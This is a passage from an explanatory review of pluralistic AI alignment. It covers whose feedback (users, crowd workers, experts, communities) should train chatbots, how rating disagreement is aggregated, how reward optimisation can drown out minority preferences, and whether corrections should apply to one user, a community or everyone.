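If groups judge responses differently, models trained on their ratings should behave differently too. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), with 1,095 Prolific participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender, on scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were likely to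 be offensive.

Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on the same measure than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

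The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with equal amounts of data from the two groups in each comparison. They used seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

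The raters' backgrounds affected the models, but a higher score doesn't mean that a group got the model it wanted. GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of white liberals. Nobody asked Black participants whether they preferred the model trained on Black participants' ratings, which a developer interested in local norms would need to know.

Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. "Women" and "conservatives" are demographic categories whose members may never have met, so there is no reason to expect them to share a settled standard the way comedy writers might.

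#### Technical choices

Ali and colleagues also varied how they handled disagreement. Most responses had at least two raters, with an average of about three. On each scale, raters disagreed on about 85% of responses. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, a developer can keep all three ratings, average them and round to 2, use the majority rating of 1, pick one rating at random, or discard the response because the raters disagreed. The table shows how much each approach reduced toxicity compared with no training.

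| Handling of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But the unanimous set may have produced poor results partly because it was small. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, and if raters agreed on only 15% of the responses, the unanimous set would contain roughly 260.

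But the number of labels can't easily explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both produce one label per response, although majority voting may lose some responses to ties. In the example, the average moves a little towards the rating of 5, while the majority vote ignores it. This supports the conclusion that dissenting ratings are worth keeping, at least when the aim is to reduce toxicity.

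The rating scale and the training method also had clear effects. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers collapsed the same ratings into agree or disagree. In a test that trained for both lower toxicity and higher emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several responses and rewards those that score above the group's average, reduced it by only 0.020.

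These differences are mostly larger than the 0.035 gap between training on women's and men's ratings. A developer could recruit raters carefully and still lose much of what they said by taking a majority vote. However, these tests measured only how much toxicity fell. To show whose preferences prevailed, the researchers would have had to check whether people overruled by the majority were happier with the model trained on every rating.

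The study raises the question of how developers should balance experts' judgements against users', but it trained only on crowd workers' ratings, so its results can't show how a model trained by experts or users would compare.

### Asking a community about its norms

In the studies above, researchers decided which qualities to ask about. *CALMA* (2025) distinguishes this approach from asking people which values matter. For instance, a survey about toxicity may show that comedians tolerate more of it, but it won't show that they object to jokes stolen from other comedians unless the researchers think to ask about that.

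For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked more open-ended questions, in eight discussions with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Experts on online abuse suggested themes, a model generated conversations about them, and the researchers picked six to ten borderline examples for each session. Participants discussed whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate and what would have been better. The researchers turned their comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules matched what people had said.

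Some rules came up in all four groups, such as giving accurate information and citing sources. Others were more local. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want it to infer race from skin colour.

In the discussions, participants also raised objections that an outsider might not think of. In one example, a chatbot attributed the small number of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers. A participant called this partly correct, but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. In another, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that his work experience disqualified him from a scholarship. A participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. A crowd worker checking for toxic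 language would probably have approved both replies.

Bergman and colleagues compared the community's rules with those that developers wrote for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set of rules in the categories that differed most clearly.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | Community rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
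| Impartiality | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Helpfulness | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Humility | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Factual accuracy | 2% | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Respect for human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

A larger share of the community's rules concerns fairness, admitting uncertainty and explaining the background to an issue. But the number of rules on a topic is a poor measure of how much people care about it, because one rule can be split into three. The examples also concerned prejudice against the participants' own groups, so fairness was almost certain to come up, while privacy or the right to vote might not have. The safest conclusion is that communities and developers can each supply rules that the other leaves out.

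In a separate review, experts compared the community's rules with legal, safety and human rights standards. Bergman and colleagues kept that feedback out of the final rules but report that it revealed some tensions between the experts and the community. They argue that deferring to experts in such cases may be a necessary corrective, even though it gives the community less say. They didn't train a model on the rules, and they say it is still unclear whether a community's rules prevent more harm than a developer's own.

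Some projects combine the sources by giving each a different job. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), researchers testing health chatbots collected data from community members, then worked with community members and specialists to decide how to judge the answers. This seems sensible for health, because patients know how they ask about an illness and doctors know which answers are dangerous.

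The method for choosing rules can also remove local norms. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a representative sample of Americans submitted more than 1,000 statements about how a chatbot should handle sensitive subjects such as mental health. The researchers looked for statements with support across ages, religions, parties and other groups. That is a good way to find rules for everyone, but by design it would exclude a norm that only one group holds.

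### When users judge for their own community

Wikipedia's volunteer editors are the closest example of a community setting its own standard for AI. They rely on programs that detect damaging changes to articles, and Kuo and colleagues built Wikibench so that editors could decide together what counts as damaging. Over about a week, 12 editors labelled 757 changes, discussed difficult ones and settled on a shared label for each change. Wikibench also recorded each editor's own label and their confidence in it.

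Keeping both makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. If editors disagree and say they are unsure, the case is probably ambiguous. If they disagree confidently, they may have different standards. In one such case, a change split a link in two. Some editors called it damaging because it broke the style guide, while others said it made the text easier to read and that the guide wasn't compulsory. Even members who know a community's norms very well can disagree about how to apply them.

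In Wikipedia's earlier labelling system, a single editor judged each change. Kuo and colleagues found 33 changes on which the old labels differed from the Wikibench labels, and asked five other editors to judge them without seeing either label. Their decisions matched the Wikibench labels more often than the old ones. This suggests that discussion brings labels closer to the community's view, although 33 changes and five editors are a small test.

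The researchers then used the Wikibench labels to compare two programs for finding damaging changes. ORES had learned from editors' explicit judgements of damage, and Revert-Risk from which changes editors had undone. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had developed Revert-Risk to replace ORES. In almost all the foundation's tests, Revert-Risk was better at predicting which changes editors would undo.

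Judged by the editors' own labels, however, ORES was better. It gave a randomly chosen damaging change a higher score than a harmless one about 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. One reason is that people also undo changes that aren't damaging. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an editor's repair of vandalism. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that someone would undo the repair, but incorrectly classed it as damaging.

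Undoing a change on Wikipedia is much like deleting or regenerating a chatbot's reply. A model trained on deletions learns to predict what users will delete, which may not be what they think is wrong. The comparison somewhat favours ORES, because ORES was tested on the same kind of question it was trained on, but that is the right kind of question to use if the goal is to learn a norm.

Wikibench is only indirect evidence about chatbots, since the editors judged changes to articles and the researchers used the labels to test programs rather than to train them. The 12 editors also weren't typical users, because they were as much experts on Wikipedia editing as users. All but one had made more than 1,000 edits to the English Wikipedia, and ten said they checked other people's changes every day.

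### Who gives feedback and who stays silent

The users who correct a model may differ from those who don't. Only about one Meta AI reply in a thousand gets a heart, and fewer than half of the companion users whom Fan and colleagues interviewed gave low ratings. Neither figure is broken down by age, language or community, so a developer can't tell from them whose norms are missing.

Even a moderate difference in how often people speak up can distort the result. Suppose 100,000 people see a type of joke, and 10,000 of them belong to a religious community. Half of that community (5,000 people) and a tenth of everyone else (9,000 people) find the joke offensive. If 1% of the offended members and 5% of the other offended people report it, the developer receives 50 reports from the community and 450 from everyone else. The community makes up 36% of those offended but sends only 10% of the reports.

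If the developer knew both reporting rates and who belonged to the community, it could count each of the community's reports five times, but it usually knows neither.

Feedback controls may put off people who would rather discuss a problem first. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that feedback buttons in chatbots send one person's opinion to the developer and discourage group feedback and discussion between users. A local norm belongs to a group, and its members may work out what they object to only by talking, as the Wikipedia editors did. A developer who receives 50 separate thumbs down has no record of that discussion, even if it took place on a forum.

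Hiring people reaches some of those who would otherwise stay silent. About 10% of PRISM participants weren't familiar with language models at all, so they were unlikely to have left feedback on one. But people also choose whether to sign up for paid work. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues say they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The study by Ali and colleagues underrepresented conservatives, older adults and gender minorities. People with strong feelings may dominate paid projects too. The Wikipedia editors had to label at least 50 changes each, and half labelled more than 150.

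### A study that would compare all three

None of these studies has users, crowd workers and experts correct the same outputs and then trains a model on each set of corrections. Aroyo and colleagues compared experts with a crowd but didn't include users or train a model, while Ali and colleagues trained models but used only crowd workers. A study that did both could choose a community with clear norms, such as working comedy writers, and proceed as follows:

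1. Comedy writers use an assistant for their own work for several weeks. The app asks for a correction after a random sample of replies, and separately records any corrections the writers make unprompted.
2. Three other groups correct the same replies with the same form: crowd workers from the general public, comedy writers hired as crowd workers, and the developer's safety experts. Everyone sees the full conversation and can rate, rewrite and explain.
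3. The researchers train copies of one model, using the same method and the same number of corrections from each group.
4. Comedy writers who took no part in the training compare the models' answers to new requests without knowing which model wrote which. Members of the public and independent experts judge the same answers for mistakes and harm.

Hiring some comedy writers as crowd workers would separate the effect of being a user from the effect of belonging to the community. If their corrections produced as good a model as the users' did, the important factor would be knowledge of the community, and a developer could hire its members. If the users' corrections produced a better model, that would suggest that people correct answers better when they asked the question themselves and need the answer. Comparing the prompted corrections with the unprompted ones would show how much people who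 volunteer feedback differ from those who normally stay silent.

If comedy writers really preferred one model's answers 60% of the time, the study would need only about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. For a preference of 55%, it would need nearly 800. It would need more if each judge made many comparisons, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

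The researchers should also repeat the training with equal budgets instead of equal numbers of corrections. Kirk and colleagues paid crowd workers £9 an hour, and Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90, depending on country and education. Safety experts might well cost more than that, while users correct replies for free. If an expert's correction is twice as useful but costs ten times as much, the developer might do better to collect more corrections from users or crowd workers.

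Finally, results for facts, style and values should be reported separately, because a single overall score would hide differences between them. For example, the model trained on safety experts' feedback might give the fewest dangerous answers but also tell the least funny jokes.

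## Whether a correction should change one user's model or everyone's

After deciding whose corrections to trust, a developer still has to decide which users each correction should affect. If a user points out that a pancake recipe is missing baking powder, the developer should fix it for everyone who asks for pancakes. If a comedian types "meaner, please", the change should probably apply only to her, or perhaps to other comedy writers too.

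| Scope | Example | What the developer needs | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | The comedian wants crueller jokes | A stored preference, or enough examples linked to her | Flattering her; leaving the next person to make the same correction |
| One community | Comedy writers accept cruel jokes about politicians | Corrections from many members, and a way to tell who is a member | Overruling members who disagree; adopting a norm that harms outsiders |
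| All users | The recipe needs baking powder | Evidence that the correction holds for anyone who asks | Imposing the majority's taste on everyone |

As with the trainee solicitor's "Dear Mr Okafor,", the correction itself often doesn't settle the scope.

### What averaging does to a minority

Take the earlier case where 70% of people prefer a mild joke, A, and 30% prefer a cruel one, B. The reward model's lead for A, which is $\ln(7/3)$ or about 0.85, looks small, but training magnifies it. The model that maximises the reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, is

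$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model is equally likely to tell either joke and $\beta$ is 0.1, then

$$\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)} = e^{\ln(7/3)/0.1} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800$$

The trained model produces the mild joke about 4,800 times as often as the cruel one, so the 30% of users who prefer the cruel one almost never see it. DPO has the same optimum, so leaving out the reward model doesn't help. Training may stop before reaching that optimum, but it moves the model toward it.

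A larger $\beta$ weakens the effect. With $\beta$ at 1, the ratio is 7 to 3, and the model tells the cruel joke 30% of the time. It chooses at random, so most comedians still get the mild joke and some other users get the cruel one. The joke suits the person asking only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if the model always tells the mild one. To do better than 70%, the developer has to know something about who is asking.

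If the app can identify comedians, it can fit a separate score difference for them, but this community model still has the averaging problem on a smaller scale. Suppose two thirds of comedians prefer the cruel joke. By the same formula, the model tells comedians the cruel joke about 1,000 times for every mild one. Most comedians get the joke they want, but the third who prefer mild jokes almost never do.

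### The cost in data and privacy

Splitting users among more models leaves less data for each model. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 independent comparisons, so a developer with 500 communities would need about 100,000 to settle a single question, such as how cruel a joke about a politician can be, separately for each community.

One person's choices are probably more consistent than a group's, but most people give little feedback. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) excludes users with fewer than five preference pairs, because they leave too little data to learn from and test on. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) keeps only users with at least three conversations, to have enough text to infer what each person is like. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, an average user would read about 5,000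 replies before leaving five hearts.

To learn one person's preferences from past corrections, a developer has to link those corrections to each other, which Anthropic can't do with ratings because it removes user IDs from them. For a community model, the developer has to identify the community's members both when the app collects corrections and when it answers. Users can state their membership, or the app can infer it from their chats. Inferring it saves users the effort, but may create a record of their religion or sexuality that they never chose to provide.

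Asking the user is often easier. The app could show the comedian both jokes, or ask how cruel she wants them to be, and save her answer as a setting that she can see and change. This requires no training, and the app doesn't have to guess which community she belongs to.

### Sorting corrections by scope

Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out complaints that didn't apply to everyone, but note that these may still be useful for personalisation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* uses nearly the opposite filter, keeping cases where reasonable users might disagree about how to answer. A developer could use both filters, applying the baking powder correction to the shared model and the vegan pasta correction to one user's settings.

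Neither test identifies a community, since the comedian's private taste and a norm shared by all comedy writers would both fail the first and pass the second. Both tests also rely on a language model's idea of what is reasonable. If that model treats pronouns as a matter of taste, it will classify a transgender user's correction as a personal preference, and the next transgender user will have to make the same correction.

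The developer could instead look at who makes the correction. If groups that usually disagree all make it, the developer has good reason to apply it to everyone. Overall support doesn't show whether they do, because a correction with 60% support might have 60% in each of two equally large groups, or 95% in one and 25% in the other. A rule that requires, say, 50% support in every group would accept the correction in the first case and reject it in the second.

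Such a test discards local norms if the developer uses it to choose rules for everyone or to keep out organised abuse. It doesn't have to if the developer uses it only to decide how widely a correction applies, because the second correction can still apply within the group where 95% support it.

Agreement between groups is a poor test for corrections about how a model treats the person it is talking to. Most users have never had a chatbot misgender them, so they have no occasion to object, and some groups might oppose the correction. Yet using one person's pronouns correctly leaves nobody else worse off. The developer can apply the rule "use the pronouns the user gives" to everyone and keep the pronouns themselves in each user's settings.

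### Models that take the community into account

A developer who knows the user's community can name it in the prompt. *ComPO* (2024) uses preferences from Reddit, whose forums are called subreddits, and puts the subreddit's name in front of the prompt during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The same two answers can then rank differently in different forums. All the forums share one model, so a small forum can presumably benefit from what the model learns elsewhere about clear writing or correct facts.

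Giving a reward model more context can worsen the language model trained with it. *KARMA* (2026) trained one reward model to predict engagement on Reddit, then another that also received the subreddit and the time of posting. This improved the predictions by about 3–4%, but a language model trained with the better predictor performed worse and behaved less consistently than one trained with the original. The reward model may have relied less on a post's text because the subreddit and time also help to predict its popularity. Since both were added together, the result doesn't show whether the subreddit caused the decline.

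A developer may not need members' corrections if it can learn from what a community accepts. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) tests this idea on seven subreddits. One of its measures, global acceptance density, identified the preferred response between 49% and 68% of the time, depending on the forum. A reward model trained on people's stated preferences, which the paper treats as an upper bound, did so 65% to 80% of the time. Global acceptance density was fairly accurate in a forum about human resources but no better than chance in one about science fiction.

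*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes other alternatives to a single score. One predicts a range of scores for each response, which can distinguish a joke that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre. Another, MaxMin-RLHF, learns several reward models for people with different preferences and trains the language model with an egalitarian objective, so that the majority's preferences don't automatically prevail.

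The strictest egalitarian rule makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose each group gets 1 point when it hears its preferred joke and 0 when it doesn't. If the model always tells the mild joke, the 70% majority gets 1 and the minority gets 0, for an average of 0.7. Under the egalitarian rule, the model tells each joke half the time, so both groups average 0.5. It would do the same if the minority were only 1% of users, which would be a large loss for everyone else. The rule makes more sense when both groups quite like a third joke. If that joke is worth 0.6 to each, the egalitarian rule favors it, while maximizing the average still favors the mild one.

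Blair and colleagues argue that keeping people's scores separate at least lets a developer make such trade-offs openly. With one shared reward model, the trade-offs happen during training and nobody has to defend them.

### When an individual model beats a shared one

Blair and colleagues also built Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a system that creates a reward model for one person through conversation. They tested it with 30 people from the University of Waterloo.

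In the first study, 21 participants watched a simulated farm, a six-by-six grid divided into four orchards with different owners. A blue character moved around collecting apples and garbage, and participants judged whether it behaved respectfully. IRDA worked as follows:

1. The system chose a few clips showing very different behaviour, and the participant explained in one to three sentences whether each was respectful.
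2. A language model guessed what the participant was basing these judgements on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested other things to consider, such as whether it took other people's apples.
3. The participant responded, and could go back and revise the earlier explanations.
4. The system asked about the clip it was least sure how to judge.
5. The whole conversation became part of the prompt for a language model that judged new clips.

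The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Each participant then labelled 50 clips. Blair and colleagues used 30 of each person's labels to train small neural networks, one for each participant and one for the whole group, and tested them on the other 20. In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would hurt someone.

| Reward model | Respect | Self-driving car |
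|---|---|---|
| Shared network, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |
| Individual network, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Language model given explanations without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |

The figures show how often each model matched a participant's own judgements. Because one label was much more common for respect, Blair and colleagues adjusted those figures so that guessing would score 50%.

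IRDA was the best method for respect, even with questions about only four clips. Both the shared and individual networks beat it for the car. When the networks used pictures of the accidents instead of a list of their features, the shared network still scored 77%, but the individual ones fell to 67%. Pooling people's labels helped when the task was harder to learn.

People agreed more about the car than about respect, with scores of 0.46 and 0.34 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for larger groups. Eight of the nine considered how many people would die, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules.

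Ideas of respect were more personal. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists 12 criteria that participants used. One person cared only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven criteria each. Some thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done it first. Only two participants used the same set of criteria.

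Blair and colleagues conclude that individual models work best when people disagree and can give only a few examples each, and shared models when people largely agree and data is plentiful. This is plausible, but the shared network's failure on respect is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Participants agreed more than chance would predict, so a model that had learned the majority's view should have scored above 50%. The shared network had 630 labels, but they covered at most 50 different clips because everyone labelled the same ones, so it may have failed to learn even what participants agreed on about respect.

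Participants labelled the test clips after the reflective dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Part of IRDA's lead may therefore come from moving people towards criteria that the language model had already named. Someone correcting a chatbot might welcome help working out what she objects to, but the developer would then be learning partly from its own model's suggestions.

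These are small studies of students and others at one university, and nobody trained an agent with the resulting reward models. But a developer could run the same comparison on a chatbot before deciding whether corrections should apply to one user or everyone. The developer would ask a sample of users to judge the same responses, then check whether a model trained on one person's judgements predicts that person's other judgements better than a model trained on everyone's.

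### Who has to do the correcting

When a correction changes only one user's model, every other user who gets the same insulting output has to correct it separately. If 10,000 users each spend ten minutes getting an AI companion to stop making the same sexist remark, they spend almost 1,700 hours in total. If the developer instead fixes the shared model after the first 20 complaints, the total is a little over three hours.

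Fan and colleagues object more broadly that asking users to correct prejudice may let platforms and developers evade their duty to prevent it. The work falls on the people the remarks hurt. Fan and colleagues compare these users to content moderators, who often suffer psychological harm from the material they review, and warn that long exposure to a biased companion could make its prejudice seem normal.

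Correcting a model also favours people with technical knowledge and emotional energy to spare. If their corrections train the shared model, it will fit them best. If corrections stay with each user, those who can't keep correcting are left with the original model.

Fan and colleagues point out that a lonely user may benefit more from depending less on an AI companion than from having its prejudice corrected. They add that if a system needs constant correction and offers little benefit, limiting or withdrawing it may be more sensible than repairing it.

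Some of the researchers in the workshops run by Arzberger and colleagues reached a similar view about their own work. One group, which wanted to protect vulnerable research participants, treated withdrawal as a deliberate choice instead of a failure. A member of that group compared using a model to herding goats, saying that a little guidance is sometimes enough, but a few stray answers can ruin the result, and the effort is rarely worthwhile outside highly specialised tasks. Others proposed daily limits on use, or a guide prompting people to consider whether the model was likely to help.

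Users who refuse to keep using a model protect only themselves, and because they also stop complaining about it, a drop in complaints doesn't prove that the model has improved.

#### Replies to the objections

Fan and colleagues reply that correcting must be voluntary and that users' wellbeing should come first. Arzberger and colleagues agree that correcting should be optional, and suggest asking for input only when it is likely to matter, for example when the stakes are high. They also say designers and developers remain responsible for harm, so users should be free to disengage without having to fix a system they didn't build.

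Making participation voluntary only partly solves the problem, because users are hardly free to decline if the uncorrected model treats them badly enough. A transgender user who doesn't correct an AI companion that misgenders them will continue to be misgendered. The choice is fair only if the model already treats users decently without their corrections, and the developer is responsible for ensuring that it does.

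This makes expert safeguards the most important of the replies. Fan and colleagues propose that experts provide a foundation and users adjust the model to their own situation. They also want platforms to limit what companions can say, and to set up channels for expert advice to users and structured problem reports from them. Then a user shouldn't have to teach a companion not to call women inferior, but might still teach it how she likes to be comforted.

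Fan and colleagues also recommend forums where users can share ways of correcting companions and vote for those that work. This would help people who lack the skill or energy to find a method themselves, and spare some of them hours of arguing with their companions. One participant in Arzberger and colleagues' workshops similarly suggested a shared library of effective prompts. However, forums also have an averaging problem, because voting favours whatever works for most members. A method that helps only disabled users might never reach the top of the list.

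### When a community's norm harms others

The members of a forum might all want a chatbot to help them find the home address of a journalist they dislike. If their corrections were sincere, consistent and independent of each other, they would pass most tests for bad-faith feedback. A reward model trained on what the community accepts would then learn to favor this abuse as accurately as any other community norm, unless the developer added a separate check.

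Members' agreement is a good reason to follow a norm that mainly affects them, but a much weaker one when the norm harms somebody else. Neither the mayor nor the journalist agreed to the norm that affects them. But mockery is an ordinary part of holding public office, and the comedian's joke doesn't put the mayor in danger, while publishing the journalist's address could endanger the journalist. A developer can therefore allow comedy writers' cruel jokes and refuse to provide the address, however many members ask for it.

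The person harmed may also belong to the community. For example, most members of a religious group might correct a chatbot until it tells women to stay with violent husbands. A woman who asks it for help may belong to the group, and the chatbot may have correctly identified her as a member. If it therefore applies the group's norm to her, it gives her the answer most likely to endanger her.

One way to avoid this is to let a user's own wishes override her community's norm, but to keep certain expert safeguards in place regardless of either. The woman could ask for advice that respects her faith, and the chatbot would still tell her how to reach safety. A community norm would then be a default that any member could reject without explaining why or telling the others.

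The safeguards have to be narrow for this to work. The safety guidelines that Aroyo and colleagues studied also covered brand promotion and controversial politics. A minimum standard that broad would bring back the single set of values that user-driven alignment is meant to avoid. Rules against threats, targeted harassment and help with violence are easier to justify, because these acts harm people who had no say in the norm. Agreement between communities can't replace these safeguards, since groups that disagree about most other things may share a prejudice against a small minority.

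Developers will still face cases where it is unclear whether a correction should change one user's model or everyone's. A joke about a prophet may be routine in a comedy club and deeply offensive to believers who later see it online. Developers could learn from more ratings how many people hold each view, but not whether the comedians' freedom should outweigh the believers' distress. They have to make that decision themselves, publish their reasons and give both groups a way to challenge it.
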